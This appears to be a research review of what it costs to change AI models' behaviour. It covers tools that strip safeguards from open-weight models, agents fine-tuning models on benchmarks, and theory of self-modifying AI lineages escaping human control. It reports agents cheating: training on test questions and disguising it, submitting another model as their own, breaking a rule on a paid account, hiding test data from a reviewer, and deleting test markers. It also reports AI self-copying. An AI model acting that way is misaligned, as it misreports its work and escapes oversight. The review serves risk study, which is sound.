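People have been removing safeguards from open-weight models and sharing the results for years. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such modified models published on a large public model hub between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that could run on ordinary computers.

Other studies found different totals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 modified models, including repackaged ones, but the search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in models whose makers had not set out to remove safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used machine learning to identify about 11,000. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results and did not have people check the sorting. The totals are evidence that there are thousands of such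 models, but they are not precise.

The modifications generally work. In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

Production accelerated in November 2025, when an automated tool reduced the work to a single command. Makers had published about 89 modified originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other methods produced roughly 150 a month, up from 89, so the tool was responsible for only part of the growth.

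This tool edits the weights directly and does no fine-tuning. In May 2026, NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that one hub listed more than 6,000 models modified by direct editing, up from about 600 in 2024. These models outnumbered those modified in other ways, according to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The counts are therefore better evidence of the demand for models without refusals than of the price of fine-tuning. They also suggest that a lack of expertise was a greater barrier than the cost of chip time, because fine-tuning a small model already cost less than a dollar, yet output rose when the work became easier.

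Many of the makers seem to be occasional hobbyists. 10a Labs found that 61% had published only one model, while 22 accounts had produced 31% of the originals. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. Businesses take part too; one company commissioned a modified model for its paid service, and volunteers then made 73 copies of it.

There is little evidence on how soon a modified version follows a release. The 10a Labs study gives publication dates for the modified models but doesn't measure the delay since the original. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media) reported one case in September 2026, in which a startup was offering a modified version of a Chinese open-weight model released the month before. That startup also edited the weights instead of fine-tuning. Since removing refusals can take minutes, the delay probably depends more on demand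 for the model than on the technical work.

Taking down the original model does little once copies exist. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from the hub, but the researchers say other copies remained elsewhere.

### What the counts leave out

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model or how many people those users harm. Sokhansanj notes that the hub counts another download whenever someone runs a model on a new machine, and that it doesn't publish figures per person. Once people have downloaded a model, they can run it without an internet connection, so its developer can't see what they ask.

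Published applications give a partial view of how modified models are used. 10a Labs found 1,643 that were built on modified models or recommended them, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could have legitimate or harmful purposes. New applications began appearing more often in mid-2025, months before the surge in modified models. The researchers link the increase in applications to easier installation. A larger supply of modified models doesn't by itself show that more people are using them.

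NPR describes a person in an extremist chat room who claimed to have used a modified model to research an attack, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither case shows that a model made a crime possible, or that the person couldn't have found the same help elsewhere. The report also describes legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and simulating attacks for the police.

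Failed attempts are also missing from public hubs. People publish the models that work and delete the ones that produce nonsense, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the models on a hub. Private modifications are missing too, including any made by the groups that would worry governments most.

### When the provider keeps the weights

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that fine-tunes a model on its own machines can screen a customer's training data, add safety examples during training, and test the finished model before letting the customer use it. Hossain and colleagues note that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning require control over the process. Filters on prompts and answers also don't help once the weights are public, because a user can run the model without them.

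Testing a model after fine-tuning catches problems that screening the training data would miss. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened refusals, and a filter for harmful examples would have rejected nothing. Testing refusals before and after training would have revealed the change. But such a test would miss a backdoor, and researchers have shown that training data can be disguised to get past a provider's filter. A provider that keeps the weights has more chances to stop a harmful change, but it can still miss one.

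The provider can also withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update had made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

The developer of an open-weight model has to test it before release, including by trying to remove its safeguards. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this with harmful fine-tuning. They also suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could first let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, watch how they misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

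## Trials in which AI agents do the fine-tuning

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people chose the data, set up the training and decided when to stop, and that work often cost more than the chip time. AI agents can now do some of it. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write and run code, search the web and work for hours on its own. If agents do the work well, the cost of changing a model's behavior falls to the chip time plus the cost of running the agent.

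### Ten hours and no starter code

PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, gives an agent ten hours on one H100 to raise a base model's score on a test. The agent has internet access but gets no starter code, data or training settings. It may not train on the test's questions or submit a different model. The benchmark has 28 tasks, one for each combination of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven tests.

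The chip costs up to about $30 per task, or $840 for all 28. The agent's usage is charged separately. Rank and colleagues list this charge "per run" without defining a run, but a run probably covers all 28 tasks, because they list about $420 per run for Claude Opus 4.5 and the log of one of its tasks shows a charge of $4.62. If so, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 for all 28 tasks, or $21 to $27 per task, which is nearly as much as the chip. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost less than $35 for all 28, or less than $1.25 per task.

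More expensive agents did not reliably train better models. Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, but GPT-5.2 reached 21.4% at about a twentieth of the usage cost. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was the most expensive agent, at about $910, and the models it trained averaged 7.4%, slightly below their 7.5% average before fine-tuning. Many of its attempts ended within three hours without producing a usable model.

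More time helped up to a point. Agents limited to one hour reached 10% to 12%, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Agents given 20 hours often stopped before the tenth hour.

### Where the best agent's improvement came from

The table compares the base models' results after fine-tuning by Opus 4.6 with their results before training, with worked examples in the prompt, and after their developers' official post-training. All figures are averages over the four models.

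| Test | Untrained | Worked examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
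| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average gives less weight to tests on which official post-training adds many points, so function calling counts for only 7.5% of it. Yet function calling accounted for more than a third of the improvement over the untrained models and all of the agent's lead over prompting with worked examples. On the other six tests combined, the agent's models did slightly worse than the prompted ones.

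Supervised fine-tuning on public datasets can quickly teach a model the command format that function calling requires, but competition mathematics needs long chains of correct reasoning. The 5.0% score is equal to 1.5 problems out of 30, compared with an average of 0.5 before training. The models are large enough to do better, since their official versions score 29.2%. But developers used thousands of GPU-hours to train those versions, and the large gain in *s1* came from training a much bigger model that was already a finished assistant.

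An agent can outperform a model's official version when it trains the model for a single task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official assistant version. However, Google was training a general assistant, and nobody checked what else the agent's version could still do.

### Cheating

An agent that trains on the test questions makes a change look cheaper than it is. Rank and colleagues had another model read the code from every attempt, and when that model found cheating, they replaced the attempt's score with the untrained model's score. Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 attempts, eight of them involving the programming test. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and slightly altered the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

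Other agents broke different rules. After several failed attempts at training, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished assistant as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had access to a paid OpenAI account for scoring answers and noted early on that it was not allowed to use the account to make training data. About four and a half hours later, it used the account for that anyway, which also shifted part of the cost of its data to the researchers. Rank and colleagues think that by then the rule was no longer in the text the model could see.

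Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.6% without being flagged for cheating, so a good score did not depend on cheating. The model that checked for cheating can miss it or flag it where there was none.

### Scores since March

In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, the best agent scores 27.9%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.5's official score on version 1.1 of the benchmark as 27.2%. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led a third-party table for version 1.2 with 43.8%. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so the difference between 23.2% and 43.8% doesn't measure how much agents improved.

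Scores on competition mathematics are no longer near zero. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised one of the four base models to 15.0% on competition mathematics and 93.5% on function calling. The developer's official version of that model scores 26.7% on mathematics and 84.0% on function calling, so the agent beat the developer at function calling and reached a little over half the developer's score in mathematics.

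### Agents rarely change their approach

An average score doesn't reveal why an agent stops improving a model. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined the records of 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench tasks. They distinguished between strategy, meaning the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages, and execution, which covers everything else, such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings. An agent's shortfall then has two parts:

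total shortfall = (best possible score − best score with the chosen strategy) + (best score with the chosen strategy − actual score)

If the best strategy could reach 80% and the agent's strategy could reach at most 60%, an agent that scores 55% can recover only 5 of the 25 missing points by executing its strategy better.

The agents seldom changed strategy between training runs, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1%). The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Across tests, Anthropic's Claude Code usually began with full fine-tuning, while OpenAI's Codex usually began with LoRA or a similar method.

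Lim and colleagues ran further experiments with Opus 4.6 and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, because a low rate of change would be sensible if the first choice were usually right. They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed each trained model. With this help, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap in scores on three tests between the untrained model and its official version, compared with 48.6% without it. The agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In the programming task, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning after the journal entries showed that supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping, but it never ran the script.

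The researchers also split some attempts into two copies. One continued alone, and the other received a single instruction from a person to switch strategy. With the same remaining budget, the second did better on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. The agent could evidently carry out the other strategy once told to, so a few minutes of an expert's time helped more than hours of extra computation. On competition mathematics, about 14 million additional tokens of the agent's work had raised the number of solved problems by one.

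Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 to do the fine-tuning because three newer Anthropic models, though more capable in general, either gave widely varying results in preliminary trials or trained on test questions.

### The skill of fine-tuning is itself trainable

People can give agents some of the missing expertise in advance. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents fixed procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. One rule requires a small trial before any large training run. The procedures raised GPT-5.4's average score on PostTrainBench from 23.2% to 26.9% and that of a weaker agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 12.1% to 19.6%. When only the training procedure was removed, GPT-5.4 did worse on one of the base models than it had with no procedures at all.

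Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the agents themselves. They turned published research into 281 practice tasks, had leading models attempt them, and kept 324 sessions that followed good practice and produced an improved model. From these they made 1,240 training examples. Fine-tuning on the examples raised the score of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 13.1% to 30.0%, compared with 27.8% for GPT-5.5 in the same evaluation. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model rose from 7.7%, barely above the untrained baseline, to 16.5%.

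This fine-tuning probably cost much less than producing its data. The 35-billion-parameter model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. If the examples averaged 100,000 tokens, four passes over them would cost about $19 by the 6ND rule, and somewhat more in practice because long texts need extra computation. Each practice session could last up to five hours, so the 324 that survived filtering may have cost up to $4,900 in chip time at the H100 price. The rejected sessions and the leading models' usage fees would add to that.

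The trained agents also had advantages over an agent starting from nothing. They worked with the AutoTrainess procedures, and the researchers had already downloaded useful datasets, including ones that other agents had used for the same benchmark.

### Agents that change dispositions

PostTrainBench mostly measures capabilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could change a model's dispositions. The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and power seeking, and for each one a small open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters to correct. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip.

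The agents could see their scores on three to five tests of the misbehavior but not the test questions. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have achieved half of the improvement needed to reach 1.0, a share of 0.5. The researchers combined the shares from the tests with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the shares' product. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on some tests and ignoring another. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

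For all ten kinds of misbehavior, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behavior on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when an agent could see only one test, its improvements did not generalize, much as Anthropic's training on test-like scenarios had not carried over to other situations.

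Repeating a successful method takes half an hour on an H200, which costs about $3.44 at the November 2026 price. Finding the method would cost close to $1,500, not counting the chip time for testing. The agents' usage came to roughly $4 an hour each, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training for the roughly 150 methods they tried on each problem would add about $516.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, at $150 an hour. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not try an idea and revise it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results.

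Chen and colleagues barred the agents from copying the behavior of a stronger model, so the methods did not depend on access to a better-behaved model. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent sessions for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of test data from the model that reviewed their code.

In a smaller trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on around 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released version on the same ten problems. Of these trials, this one came closest to having an agent change a model as large as those behind the leading agents. The agent didn't train or measure the rest of Opus 4.8's behavior, so the trial provides little evidence about it.

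### A model that trains itself

Most of these agents trained a separate model, usually a much smaller one, rather than themselves. An exception is SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). In SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes its own training data about it, such as a list of implications. Software then fine-tunes the model on that data with LoRA and tests it without showing it the passage. The model writes several versions of the data, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that led to better test scores.

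In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote its own training data from short encyclopedia passages. After training on a passage alone, it answered 33.5% of questions about the passage correctly. Adding data it had written before any reinforcement learning raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote better data, which raised the score to 47.0%, about the same as the 46.3% it reached with data from the much larger GPT-4.1.

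As SEAL trained the model on one passage after another, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. SEAL has no step that protects what the model learned before. The loss resembles the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

Each trial also took 30 to 45 seconds of fine-tuning and testing, which costs about 3 to 4 cents at $3 an hour. A search through 1,000 versions would cost up to $40. The search needs questions with known answers, which people had written for these passages. People had also built the software that ran the training, so the model supplied only the training data.

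### What tuning a model of the agent's own size would add

An agent fine-tuning a small model can make mistakes and try again, because it can train and test several versions in a day. Full fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one H100. A trillion-parameter model would need about 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s, and ten hours would cost $6,000. LoRA would cut this to roughly 25 H100s and $750, though the calculations would need some additional memory.

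The agent also has to keep running while a copy of its weights is being trained. An agent used through a paid service shares its chips with many other users, so its work on a task can cost a dollar or two. An agent that ran on its own chips would need a second set, which for a trillion-parameter model would add up to $750 over the same ten hours.

Researchers are already using more hardware as the models grow. In *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), agents train a 30-billion-parameter model that handles images, sound and video, using eight chips for up to 24 hours. At $3 per chip-hour, an attempt would cost up to $576, about 19 times the limit for a PostTrainBench task. Full post-training costs far more than one narrow change. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly coming to require more resources than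 most researchers have, as pretraining did by early 2023.

A copy of a leading agent would also be harder to improve than the base models in PostTrainBench. Those models often fail because they don't answer in the required form, which a leading agent already does. A leading agent can also write better training examples than a small model would, but it has no such advantage over a copy of itself. However, SEAL and the work on dispositions show that a stronger teacher isn't always necessary.

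For closed models, access is a bigger obstacle than money. An agent running on Claude or GPT uses the same service as any customer, so it can't directly read or change the model's weights. It could buy fine-tuning if the developer sold it for that model, but the developer would keep the changed weights. The trial with Opus 4.8 was possible because Anthropic's own researchers ran it.

Open-weight models remove that obstacle, but until recently they lacked the skill. When Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, trained the PostTrainBench models, they scored 7.2%, slightly lower than before training. By November 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from DeepSeek's open-weight line, had scored 36.4% in the evaluation by Gao and colleagues, well above GPT-5.5. The 35-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues trained scored lower than DeepSeek's but would be fairly cheap to retrain. Full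 fine-tuning of a model that size takes about 560 gigabytes of memory, so eight H100s would be enough, and ten hours on them would cost $240. Gao and colleagues had both agents train only the four small models, so neither trained a copy of itself.

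## What a lineage that changes its own weights could adapt cheaply

An open-weight agent that can fine-tune other models could in principle fine-tune a copy of itself, and that copy could do the same. The result would be a lineage, meaning a model and the copies descended from it. Biologists say a population evolves by natural selection when it has inheritance (offspring resemble their parents), variation (individuals differ from one another) and selection (some inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave).

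When a model only copies its weight file, its lineage has inheritance but no variation. If one copy lasts longer than the others because it happens to run on a cheaper server, its own copies are no more likely to last, because they have the same weights as all the rest. The lineage can adapt only if something changes the weights, and the price depends on how that is done.

### Ways for a model to reproduce

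Hintze tested three ways of reproducing that do produce variation. In one, a tiny language model learned to write out its genome, a short program. Running the program trained a new model from random weights to write the same program, and copying errors acted as mutations. Hintze started a population of 100 from a model that copied its program poorly, and gave every model the same computing budget for training itself and producing offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, and all the survivors carried the same two beneficial mutations. An earlier trial selected only for fast reproduction. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places for parents in one generation, and the population died out in the next because the mutant's offspring couldn't reproduce.

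These models could also adapt to a task. In a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, one lineage went from chance to a perfect score in 107 steps. That took 1.25 hours on one GPU, which costs less than $4 at $3 an hour. The program varied only the part of itself that played the game, so the part that handled copying stayed mostly intact. Information that had no effect on reproduction decayed. Another lineage carried 100 such facts, and 26 of them contained errors after 300 steps.

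Random changes to the weights themselves worked badly. Hintze had a model with 10,761 weights play the same game and let hundreds of populations evolve for up to 5,000 generations at four mutation rates. Average success rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve others stopped evolving after a mutation disabled the line of code that made mutations. Models with this defect took over because none of their offspring had new harmful mutations. Hintze then prevented exact copies from reproducing in 80 further populations, and all 80 died out.

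The copying code made up about 70% of the program each model wrote, so most mutations that affected the program changed that code and often broke it. Fine-tuning calculates which way to move each weight, so the failure of random mutation is weak evidence about a lineage that fine-tunes its copies.

Hintze's third method, teaching, used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, as the parent. The parent generated 2 billion tokens of text, and a new model that started with random weights learned from them. On seven standard tests, the child recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance. On a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, a child with a third of the margin would score 35% if its parent scored 55%. The job took about two days on an H200, which Hintze prices at $100 to $200. At the November 2026 rate of $6.88 an hour, it would cost about $330.

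More teaching would help, but it's unclear how much. Hintze projects that 10 billion tokens would pass on about two thirds of what the parent knows. However, the curve that best fits the test scores levels off at 41%, and a straight line fits about as well. A child of that size would take 10 to 16 days to make. Teaching is therefore the most expensive of these methods and among the least faithful, while copying the model's file is exact and almost free.

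The models that can organize their own reproduction are also larger than those that are cheap to teach. When Hintze asked other models to write a working genome, the smallest that succeeded had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model in the teaching experiment.

The remaining option is to copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on training data that the lineage also inherits and varies. The copy would start with everything its parent knew, and each generation would require one fine-tuning run. Hintze calls this Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life. Hintze proposed the method but did not test it, and knows of nobody who has. SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data, does only part of this.

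### Why inherited learning is faster than selection

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares Lamarckian change with selection mathematically. In its model, every individual chooses action A or B in each generation, and only those who choose the right one leave offspring. If A is right 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose A. A lineage whose members all chose A would die out the first time B was right.

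Let p be the probability that A is right and f the share of the lineage that chooses it. The growth lost in each generation, compared with a perfectly adapted lineage, is

growth lost = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the environment changes so that A is right 60% of the time instead of 40%, while the lineage still chooses A 40% of the time. It loses 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081. A typical generation leaves it about 8% smaller relative to a well-adapted lineage, and after ten generations it is less than half that lineage's size.

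Lo and Zhao simulated this change in a population where one individual in 10,000 already had the right behavior. They counted how many generations it took to eliminate 99% of the lost growth.

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation | 22 |
| The same, plus one trial variant per generation | 6.2 |

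Selection alone is slow because the population adapts only as its rare well-adapted individuals multiply. If they started out ten times rarer, adaptation would take about 28 generations longer. With inherited learning, everyone else improves too. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 generations. Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so about 1% of the original loss remains.

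In this example, learning outperforms selection in the long run only if it closes at least 7.8% of the gap per generation, so the assumed 10% is barely enough. Lo and Zhao also assume that learning and trial variants always move toward the target, but real fine-tuning often doesn't. The generation counts illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts for AI systems.

Adapting quickly doesn't help a lineage if the test it uses to choose variants rewards the wrong behavior. Suppose the test rewards choosing A 50% of the time, when 60% would be best. The lineage moves to 50% and stays there, losing 0.020 in every generation, while its test scores keep improving. Trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection can still correct the population if some individuals kept the right behavior, but in this case at about a quarter of its original speed, because those individuals now differ less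 from the rest.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test used to detect it.

### Better descendants are not guaranteed

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models each AI as a program that designs its successors, without assuming that the changes go in the right direction. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that allocation is the program's fitness. A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation over a very long time.

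Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown 3-fold and B's 512-fold, so the program that was fitter at the start has produced the smaller line.

Fitness can decline forever, for instance if each program designs only one, slightly worse successor. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, fitness approaches the highest reachable level. Exact copying stopped evolution in Hintze's frozen populations, where every offspring was a copy, but in Harris's model a few exact copies preserve a good design while other offspring vary.

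Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, evolution favors deception along with real ability. As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgment. But the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed an automatic test, so removing people from the evaluation wouldn't be enough if the test had a loophole.

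### Domesticated or feral

Biologists and philosophers disagree about how close AI is to evolving without human control. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026) argues that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

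They don't find the comparison with animal breeding reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which didn't affect whether the farmer could control them, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might. Imperfect control would also favor whichever systems escaped it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three add that AI could evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. They want humans to keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction.

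The philosopher Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems are domesticated, because companies, customers and regulators all select for obedience and usefulness. They thought the danger would come only if AIs went feral, reproducing without human supervision. Boudry later answered the PNAS paper in a commentary called *Domesticated, not feral*.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how near it is. They point to open-weight models, which are cheap to copy and modify and which many people select for their own purposes. Boudry compares this to dog breeding, where many breeders also do the selecting, and thinks a model that someone adapts for crime reflects a human intention. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents with tests that people chose.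 Boudry expects that some AIs will eventually go feral, but that defenders would keep up with them, as they have with computer viruses.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty is no reason to delay action when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They also argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but think the abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

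Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution also has downsides, such as losing the benefits of a technology, and that breeders managed for millennia without understanding their animals' genes. Boudry also denies that today's models deceive in the biological sense, because a model's success at deceiving someone doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be.

The price evidence supports part of each position. Removing a safeguard from an open-weight model costs so little that no central authority controls which versions exist, as Müller and colleagues fear. But people made and chose the thousands of modified models on public hubs, which fits Boudry's description. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to make variants plentiful, no matter who or what selects among them. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction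 between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### What $1,000 would buy

The ranking below is an inference. No study has observed a lineage in the wild that copies itself and retrains the copies, and the prices come from experiments that people set up. The table lists the cheapest kind of adaptation first, with compute priced at $3 per H100-hour.

| Adaptation | Price | What $1,000 buys |
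|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Almost nothing to copy; $3 an hour to run a copy with 8 billion parameters | One copy running for 14 days |
| Editing instructions or memory | $0.00003 each time the same model reads a 1,000-token note | 30 million readings |
| Shifting a disposition | 7.5 cents for 500 examples, 8 billion parameters | 13,000 training runs |
| Sharpening a skill the model already has | $21 for 1,000 worked solutions, 32 billion parameters | 47 training runs |
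| Adding facts | $91 for the contents of 265 texts, 8 billion parameters | About 11 such collections, or 2,900 texts |
| Gaining a new general ability | No reliable price; DeepSeek's reasoning training cost $294,000 | 0.3% of that training |

Copying comes first because it requires no training, but every copy needs a chip to run on. The 14-day figure is for a small model. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 H100s just to hold its weights, so $1,000 would keep one copy running for about 17 hours. For a large model, the hardware to run the copies would cost more than making them.

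Many agents keep instructions or notes that they read at the start of a task. Editing this text changes their behavior without changing the weights, and a descendant can inherit it as a file. However, the model has to process the text again for each task unless the software saves the result. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 0.04 seconds to read a 1,000-token note, so about 2,200 readings cost as much as the 7.5-cent fine-tuning job. A lineage that performed the same task millions of times would save money by training the change into the weights, if the training worked as well as the note.

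Notes can provide much of the improvement that training does, though they can't supply every ability. In PostTrainBench, worked examples in the prompt recovered about two thirds of the best agent's improvement, with no training.

The order of the middle rows is less certain than it looks in the table. The $21 run used a model four times as large as the others. The same training on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $5, which is still between the cost of a disposition and the cost of a library of facts. But teaching a model the contents of 200 short passages cost only about ten cents, so a few facts can be cheaper than a skill. A disposition that has to hold up in unfamiliar situations can cost far more than 7.5 cents once you include the work of designing and checking the examples.

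The price of adding facts also excludes the cost of generating the rewritten text, which came to 455 million tokens for each collection of 265 texts. At $1 per million tokens, about the most that hosting companies charge for gpt-oss-120b, this would add $455 per collection, so the $1,000 would cover fewer than two collections instead of 11.

The bottom row is the least certain. The $294,000 excludes the cost of the base model, and it may have paid for making an existing ability reliable instead of adding a new one. Going by Hintze's teaching experiment, a lineage could produce five to ten taught children for $1,000. Each would have 0.6 billion parameters and a third of its parent's margin over chance, and none would have an ability the parent lacked.

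Models that could run this process themselves cost more to train than the small ones in the table. Ten hours of full fine-tuning for the 35-billion-parameter agent from Gao and colleagues costs about $240, so $1,000 would pay for four sessions.

### Testing can cost more than training

Each of the 13,000 training runs would produce a variant of unknown quality. To adapt, a lineage has to keep the better variants, which requires measuring their quality.

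Small improvements are expensive to detect. Suppose the parent succeeds on 50% of tasks and a variant on 52%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each model has to attempt about 5,000 tasks. If an answer takes 500 tokens, testing a variant takes 2.5 million tokens, which cost $2.50 at $1 per million. Training it cost 7.5 cents. A small model might cost a tenth as much to run, but testing would still cost over three times as much as training. At $1 per million tokens, $1,000 pays for training and testing about 390 variants.

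Larger improvements are much cheaper to find. A gain of ten points needs only about 200 attempts, one twenty-fifth as many. A lineage with little money could therefore find big, obvious improvements but would struggle to accumulate the small ones through which biological evolution usually proceeds.

The experiments with AI agents show a similar gap. Chen and colleagues spent close to $1,500 finding a way to correct one kind of misbehavior in a small model, and applying the method again would cost $3.44. With $1,000, a lineage could apply a known method about 290 times but couldn't pay for a search of that size.

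Trying more variants at once also has diminishing returns. In Lo and Zhao's example, ten variants per generation instead of one cut the time to adapt from 6.2 generations to 3.9, but the number of variants to make and test rose from about 6 to 39. They estimate the total cost as

cost ≈ (1 + c × n) ÷ speed of adaptation

where n is the number of variants per generation and c is the cost of each one, compared with a generation of ordinary learning. With their figures for speed, trying one variant per generation saves money only if c is below about 2.9. At $2.50 per test and 7.5 cents for training, c would be over 30, and the cheapest course would be to learn without searching at all. A real lineage couldn't safely do that, because it can't count on untested learning to go in the right direction as the model does.

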